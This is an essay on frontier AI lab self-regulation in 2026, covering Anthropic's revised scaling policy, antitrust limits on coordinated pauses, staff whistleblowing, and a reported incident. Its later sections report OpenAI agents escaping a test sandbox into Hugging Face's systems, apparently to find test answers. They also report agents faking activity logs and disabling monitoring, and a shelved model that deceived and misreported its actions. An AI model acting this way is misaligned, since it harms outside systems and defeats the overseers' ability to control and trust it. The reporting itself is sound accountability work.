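Anthropic weakened other promises about the future too. It had planned to protect its model weights against theft by foreign governments once models became capable enough, but now only recommends that standard for the whole industry. The old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond current models, while the new one covers only the next level. Version 3 also removed the threshold for a model that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, along with the promise to argue in detail that such a model's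 risks were acceptable. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached this threshold.

Anthropic's old promise was always conditional. The company could lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was passing the same threshold, though it said it would then press the US government to act. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic was binding itself, although it could always revise the policy.

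Even so, the change was substantive. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if its rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if its rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead. This matters most when nobody is sure what the rivals are doing, because Anthropic now needs a reason to tighten its rules rather than a reason to loosen them.

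Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the collective action problem as one reason for the change. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's other reasons included the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold and the US government's lack of action.

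Anthropic says the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but it changed the rule in advance because it thought the situation likely. Its argument also assumes that a company that paused would soon lose its influence. A company with billions in revenue could presumably keep studying its existing models for some time, so its influence would fade gradually, and a short pause might do it little harm. The argument is much stronger against a pause of several years.

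### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic still promises to maintain the protections against chemical and biological weapons that it introduced in 2025, whatever its rivals do. It also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company achieved this on October 6, almost three months early.

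The other main addition is a risk report every three to six months, which also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

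Anthropic has not completely given up promising to delay. An appendix to the policy commits it to doing so in two cases, both of which involve "highly capable" models:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
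- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

These promises resemble the winning strategy in Han and colleagues' model, because Anthropic will be careful if the other companies are. But they leave out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

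The distinction now matters in practice because Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. A model that crosses this threshold counts as highly capable. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise for a company with a clear lead may still never apply.

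None of the four later versions restored the old promise. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but did not require it to. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

In July, version 3.4 changed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic does not consider the threshold crossed if AI makes research much faster but other factors keep overall progress steady. Version 3.4 also narrowed who is guaranteed access to fully unredacted risk reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic still listed this version as current on December 2.

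### The argument over version 3

Williams and Freund, the two GovAI researchers, disliked the new policy at first but now favor it on balance. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the existing danger. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company will not follow.

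They also welcome the risk reports, particularly their coverage of internal models, and note that Anthropic has not lowered any existing safeguard. Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost. This commitment could start a modest race to the top, although Anthropic does not promise to delay anything while it catches up.

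Williams and Freund's main objection is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. A pause would also have been a costly signal that the company took the danger seriously, and might have moved governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They were less troubled by this than some critics because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

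But many people had believed the promise, and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund understand why those people may now doubt its other promises. They also think Anthropic could have bound itself in less burdensome ways, such as by guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level. They argue that if competition is the real problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. It has since asked Congress for binding rules, which partly answers that complaint.

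The argument from honesty is a persuasive reason to abandon a promise that Anthropic did not expect to keep, but it doesn't show that the company had to replace the promise with so little. Guaranteeing staffing or requiring a board vote would not have given a competitor the lead.

### Competitor clauses in other frameworks

OpenAI and Google also take their rivals into account. OpenAI's clause on rivals that release dangerous models without safeguards is riskier than Anthropic's in one respect, because a careless rival can lead OpenAI to weaken protections it already has. The clause limits the damage by requiring OpenAI to stay stricter than that rival. If two companies both had this clause, they could not keep lowering their standards in response to each other, since only one of them can be the stricter. But a third company without such a rule could lead both to lower their standards almost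 to its own.

Google's comparison with models already on the market is harder to monitor. If each company compares its model with those already available, every release can seem to add only a little danger, even when the total is rising quickly. Google also wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that whether it adopted the whole framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models as far as is "commercially practicable", which depends partly on competitors, although Meta does not name them.

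### Pressure from the state

Governments can add to the pressure as customers. OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to them through the software company Palantir. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. By that summer the US Defense Department had awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company that refuses such work loses the money, and a rival can still supply the armed forces with AI.

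In February 2026, the same week Anthropic published version 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company permit all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that his department would treat the company as a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms that a foreign adversary might exploit.

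Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work. It accepted the wording about lawful uses but said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures that month, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related order.

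Here the state was punishing a company for keeping its promise. In the second game, where trust is enough, a penalty of more than 1 on each company that keeps its promise makes breaking it the better choice again. Yet Anthropic held to its limits, though that same week it had dropped its promise to pause. Some customers seem to have rewarded it, since Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. The company could also afford to lose the contract, while a smaller developer that depended on the Defense Department might not have refused.

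### The delays of 2026

OpenAI has voluntarily held back a finished model, which no company would do if companies were always playing the first game. On September 28, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authority and whether it reported its actions accurately.

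This was a real sacrifice, but probably a limited one. OpenAI was already selling the predecessor, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers also have little use for a model that misreports what it has done, so safety and commercial interest largely favored the same decision. A model that was excellent for ordinary customers but also helped terrorists would be a harder test.

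*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety when it paused some of its training in August. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That cost may be a better sign of commitment than a short pause, because OpenAI has to keep paying it while a less careful rival can spend the money on a faster model.

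OpenAI's leaders do not seem to think acting alone is enough. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a staff meeting where Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers, along with government measures that "shift incentives".

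Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. It postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are usually so close together, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports.

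Anthropic had also held back some launches until its filters against misuse improved, and restricted the use of one frontier model inside the company. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei calling these "costly delays". Investors did not appear to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although one day's trading can have many causes.

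The six-week delay to pretraining may give the public very little extra time, even if it is a serious commercial concession. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

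Anthropic's other experiment may achieve more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while AI came to automate research, full automation of research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

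Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's position to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been a better figure than 50. The estimates mostly support his view that the wait has little effect, although it could make a longer wait easier to adopt later.

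The delays still show that competition does not force companies to train or release every model as soon as they can. They are weaker evidence that companies will keep promises, because Anthropic's policy did not require its November delay and OpenAI decided for itself what standard GPT-6.1 Astra had to meet. Both companies were also among the leading developers, and no rival has yet overtaken either of them because of a promise.

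### The antitrust obstacle

Companies could delay their models for longer if they agreed to do it together, but American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay its own model whenever it likes, but a joint promise to delay can look like a cartel's agreement to limit supply. Customers who sue and win can recover three times their losses.

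Good intentions offer companies limited protection under antitrust law when they agree not to compete. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe construction, but the Court would not accept that competition itself was dangerous. Courts have reason to be suspicious of such claims. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-reducing equipment, and the companies settled. Agreements to share safety tests are easier to defend than agreements to slow development, because shared tests can improve a product without restricting its supply.

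The risk became concrete on September 18, 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The subscribers claim that the leaders' public support for a slower pace amounts to an unlawful agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Similar statements alone will not win the case, because courts require evidence that competitors actually agreed. But even a weak case can make the companies' lawyers wary of further meetings. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks on safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

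The lawsuit is directly relevant to the second game, in which each company holds back only if it expects the other to do the same. The companies can create that expectation most easily by talking to each other, but doing so exposes them to an antitrust claim. The White House Accord, whose signers plan to meet regularly and write shared standards, does not remove this risk, because a president's approval does not by itself exempt companies from antitrust law.

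In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test methods or warnings about incidents. A statute would be safer for an industry-wide slowdown, because companies that obey the same law do not have to make a deal with one another.

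## Do ethics codes and staff pressure change what companies do?

When competition tempts managers to break a promise, their staff may be the only people who learn of it in time to object. Ethics codes are supposed to make staff more likely to object, and researchers have tested whether reading one changes what software developers say they would do.

### An experiment with the ACM code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 11 short dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Some dilemmas were based on questions that programmers had posted in an online forum, and others came from an older study of business students. Participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One dilemma was whether to copy company code to a personal drive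 and work at home or stay late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during official tests.

Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that the culture was based on the ACM code, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text.

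Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, for students or professionals. In the Volkswagen-like case, 43% of the professionals who saw the code would have built the cheating software, compared with 38% of those who didn't.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. In a case about the responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals with the code and 59% of those without it chose the same option. With about 50 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal rather than with no appeal at all. As McNamara and colleagues acknowledge, they measured what people intended to do, while a real developer might lose a job over the decision.

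Reading a code once is also very different from working for years among colleagues who refer to it and can punish people for ignoring it. The result is decent evidence that a professional body won't change much just by publishing a code, but almost no evidence about the effect of a code that somebody enforces.

Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal was a better predictor. None of the 19 students who mentioned it would have built the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from notorious cases than from principles. That is plausible, but the researchers did not choose at random who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may be more careful anyway.

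### Having a code and enforcing it

McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and others that found no effect. Enforcement may explain part of the difference. In 2010 Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño published a meta-analysis pooling many studies on why people make unethical choices at work. Once they allowed for other features of the workplace, having a code made no detectable difference, but people made fewer unethical choices where the employer enforced one. Some other reviewers have found that codes do a little good by themselves, so the finding about enforcement is the more reliable one. It is still mostly a correlation, since employers who enforce their codes may also hire more scrupulous people.

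At a frontier developer, the managers who enforce the company's rules are often the people staff are complaining about. Volkswagen had the same problem. McNamara and colleagues note that its engineers objected to management about the cheating software but did not report it to the authorities. The engineers seem to have known it was wrong, so a better ethics code would probably not have helped.

Much less is known about what usually happens when AI developers raise concerns. In pilot interviews, McNamara and colleagues found that people were reluctant to discuss their own ethical decisions face to face. Most of what outsiders know about frontier companies comes from staff who talked to journalists, signed letters or resigned. This evidence overrepresents failures, because cases where a manager listens to a warning and fixes the problem rarely make the news.

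### The warnings that OpenAI's executives brushed aside

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned senior executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. They spoke anonymously, but reporters saw the messages.

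OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (Yang 杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its development and needed to improve faster.

OpenAI eventually expanded its monitoring, which seems to be much of what the two employees had wanted. But it did so after the break-in, so the executives were probably responding to the harm rather than to the emails. The employees had also done what most codes recommend by raising a specific problem early, through internal channels, with people who could fix it.

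### Staff letters

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 collectively asked the US government to help with an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, in case that became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. One of them was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

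An employee letter is a weak test of staff pressure when the company's leader signs it too. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also welcomed the letter. In its reply, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company agreed that "at some point in the future" the world might need to slow AI down, and hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools for doing so. Neither company had to give anything up to agree, because the signers had not asked any company to slow down on its own.

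Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to the letter. Both were also investigating break-ins by their models at the time, which gave them a strong reason to pause anyway. On August 28, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra. The White House Accord followed in September, and none of its four layers concerns slowing development.

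Staff have also written letters their employers did not want. In early 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged both companies to resist military pressure to loosen their limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. OpenAI still made its deal with the Defense Department. The protest may have made OpenAI more eager to announce limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Anthropic's public refusal to drop its own limits explains this at least as well.

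The clearest success came in 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested to make the company give up Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. But it dropped that promise in 2025, by which time its rivals were selling to the military. Employees can apparently win a promise and then lose it once they stop watching or competition gets stronger.

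### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon's post announcing that he had left Anthropic reached far more people than any of the letters, with more than 115 million views within days. He objected to the whole race to build self-improving AI, so Anthropic could not answer his complaint by correcting a mistake. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared that it would later because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

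Two of Coxon's former colleagues publicly supported much of what he had said. According to Nolan, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Their support made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a lone pessimist. It also makes Anthropic's position look stranger, since the people who run its safety research consider the project extremely dangerous and are still working on it.

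On September 12, five days after Coxon's post, Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes this as a response to the safety concerns. Coxon probably contributed by drawing public attention to them, but the break-in at Hugging Face had created much of the concern and was also among his reasons for resigning.

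David Robinson made a more specific complaint when he resigned from OpenAI and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3. In three and a half years at the company, he had helped draft its framework for severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the models improve. The Beijing News (新京报) reports in *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026) that he wants frontier developers to copy aviation and nuclear power, where several layers of protection keep an occasional human error from becoming a disaster.

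OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The wider protections it set out in November are closer to what Robinson wanted, but the company had already said in August that it needed a broader approach, so he may not have influenced the change.

Robinson's opinion of the company matters more than most because he helped write its rules. He thinks the problem is the culture, not a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That fits the research on ethics codes fairly well, since people rushing from one launch to the next have little time to apply existing rules.

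### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three people from its safety teams. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups OpenAI had allowed to examine its records. Jasmine Wang had coined the word "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown. All three say OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outsiders.

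Their accounts differ in the details. Balesni says the company told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing any of its intellectual property. Korbak says he heard only a vague complaint about how he had communicated with METR, and that OpenAI put nothing in writing. Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

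OpenAI denies that it dismisses people for raising concerns. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with the outside evaluators. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because the company has not published its evidence and METR declined to comment.

In a joint letter, the three dismissed employees asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor what models do, and let its safety staff talk openly with safety staff elsewhere. An OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with these requests. But the three also warned that their dismissal was frightening former colleagues. It could frighten them even if OpenAI had good grounds, since employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake. Giving each of the three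 a clear written explanation would have taken the company little effort and made its promise to welcome concerns more believable.

### Whether to leave or stay

One reason to stay is that outsiders depend on people inside. METR and Redwood could investigate the break-in because OpenAI gave them access and someone like Korbak could answer technical questions. Hubinger's and Marks's statements also carried weight because both men still worked at Anthropic. If everyone who cared about safety had already left, Coxon would have had no senior colleagues to confirm what he said, and there would be much less debate inside the companies.

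Bengio wants researchers who put safety first to leave the companies. He quotes Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" at work, in which people accept that the race will happen and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can. This is a serious objection to staying, because an employee who plans to use their influence at the decisive moment may get used to each compromise and never decide that the moment has come. Bengio also doubts that governments will regulate in time, so he does not want researchers to wait inside the companies for a law.

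Benton describes safety researchers who feel trapped between leaving their jobs to less conscientious people and taking part in enormous harm. He chose METR partly because he thinks the public will not support restraint unless it can see what frontier companies are doing. He wants companies to meet minimum safety standards and let independent assessors check that they do.

Employees have most power when they threaten to leave together, whereas Bengio asks people to choose individually. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He returned within five days. The employees were defending their chief executive, and the value of their shares may have depended on the outcome, so they might not do the same for a safety rule. Still, a company that needs its researchers would find it very hard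 to ignore a credible threat from even a tenth of them.

Nobody has good evidence on whether leaving or staying does more good overall. The answer probably depends on the job. A safety researcher who can delay a release or show problems to an evaluator has a better reason to stay than someone who makes models more capable, because capability work directly speeds up the race. Robinson's experience is discouraging for safety researchers, though, because he had about as much influence over OpenAI's written rules as an employee could expect and concluded that it was not enough.

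### Contracts, shares and legal protection

Employees who want to warn the public may have to give up money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from ever criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, refused even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released most former employees from the agreements. Publicity changed the company's conduct within weeks, perhaps because the terms were so hard to defend.

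Shares can keep people quiet even without such an agreement. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, while the company was preparing to sell stock to the public. He would have received his first shares two months later. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's success, although he still owns shares in OpenAI. Most employees who have stayed longer have much more to lose, and those who keep their shares after leaving still have a financial reason not to damage the company.

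Staff who raise concerns may also face retaliation. In a June 2024 open letter, a group of former OpenAI employees alleged that AI companies had punished people who spoke out, as The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, so they offer little help to those who report dangerous practices that are still legal.

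California's SB 53 was supposed to fill part of that gap, but it protects only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who finds a dangerous fault while making a model faster is probably not covered.

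SB 53 clearly covers few of the people who spoke out in 2026. Coxon worked on training models, and he was not reporting a specific breach. Robinson's job probably qualified, but he wrote for a magazine, and the law does not list the press among the places where staff may report. Balesni and Korbak also worked on safety, but they spoke to METR, which is not on the list either, so the law would not obviously protect what they said.

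The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives have the best claim to protection under SB 53, provided that assessing such risks was part of their job and the danger was serious enough to meet the law's definition. The law might then have stopped OpenAI from punishing them, but it would not have required the executives to delay the tests.

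## Does outside enforcement make the difference?

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September 2026. The company's executives cannot lawfully ignore it, as they were free to do with the concerns of two employees. Other industries have tried self-regulation with and without this kind of legal compulsion, and the results differed a good deal.

### Biologists, chemical companies and nuclear operators

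In July 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The precautions for riskier experiments included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

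The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. A laboratory that broke the guidelines risked losing money that few university biologists could do without. When it became clear that the scientists had probably overestimated the danger, the NIH relaxed the rules within a few years, without a new law.

Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can agree to pause work for some months, and that a funder can then hold them to rules they helped write. But frontier developers get their money from investors and customers, who don't make it conditional on following such rules. The NIH guidelines had the same gap, since they did not bind companies that paid for their own research.

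The chemical industry tried self-regulation without a funder or anyone else to enforce it. Its American trade association launched Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members agreed to principles and to codes on matters such as preventing pollution. In its early years the programme had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties for falling short.

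*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members' pollution with that of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. It used the toxic releases that American plants must report to the government, and adjusted for differences such as plant size. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, who tried to correct for which companies join, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% on average.

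Companies may have used their membership as cover, as critics of ethics washing would expect. The comparison with AI is imperfect because hundreds of plants release chemicals every day, while the worst AI harms would be rare and sudden. A few frontier developers can also watch one another more easily than companies in a large industry can. Nobody has figures for AI developers comparable to those in the two studies, which were possible only because a law made every plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined.

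American nuclear operators did much better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants, and the companies' chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting. The average number of unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to about one a year by the mid-1990s.

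Besides peer pressure, operators faced higher insurance premiums for plants with poor grades, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees (1994) describes how managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania resisted INPO's criticism for years. The commission shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its management had failed, and the top executives soon left. The commission also tightened its own rules after 1979, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

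Most utilities had local monopolies at the time, so they lost nothing by helping one another. Each also knew that an accident anywhere could close its own reactors. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and one company's break-ins have not shut down another company's models. The White House Accord copies INPO's private inspections, but it has no equivalent of the regulator that could close Peach Bottom.

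### The agents that left their tests

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models left a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI was measuring how good the models were at hacking and had switched off their usual safety filters to get an accurate result. The agents seem to have been looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion.

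California Attorney General Bonta later sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

Other cases soon came to light. Anthropic found the three break-ins in its old test records, and Meta disclosed one involving a model in development. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. According to Bonta, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How serious these incidents were is unknown, because Bonta says the company refused to give details of all of them.

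The public learned about the July attack because the two companies chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but they could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. Their report is therefore useful for understanding what the agents did, but it offers little evidence on whether OpenAI was negligent, which is what an enforcer most needs to know.

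### Why SB 53 did not require a report

At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The definition of a critical safety incident, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has four parts:

| What counts as an incident | Why the attack fell outside, or probably did |
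|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, takes them or changes them, causing death or injury | Nobody reported that anyone had taken or changed weights, or that anyone was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | The damage was nowhere near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
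| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this materially raises catastrophic risk | The exception for tests may apply, and the increase in risk is hard to prove |

The loss-of-control clause fits the attack best, but it applies only when someone is injured, and that requirement is the main reason the law did not cover the attack. A company can lose control of hundreds of agents for days without having to tell the state, as long as the agents injure no one.

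It is less clear whether the deception clause applied. The law makes an exception only for tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking, although KQED reports that the exception covers this kind of test. A prosecutor could argue that the clause applied because METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but it would be hard to prove that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

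A later discovery may fit the clause better. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so deceptively while doing ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI told the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

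Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. It is much harder to say whether the bill's annual audits would have prevented the attack.

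OpenAI had opposed both bills, but on August 21 it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It also proposed covering "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information.

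This definition would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face without requiring an injury. As quoted, though, it would leave out agents that attack only their own developer's systems. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own systems and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

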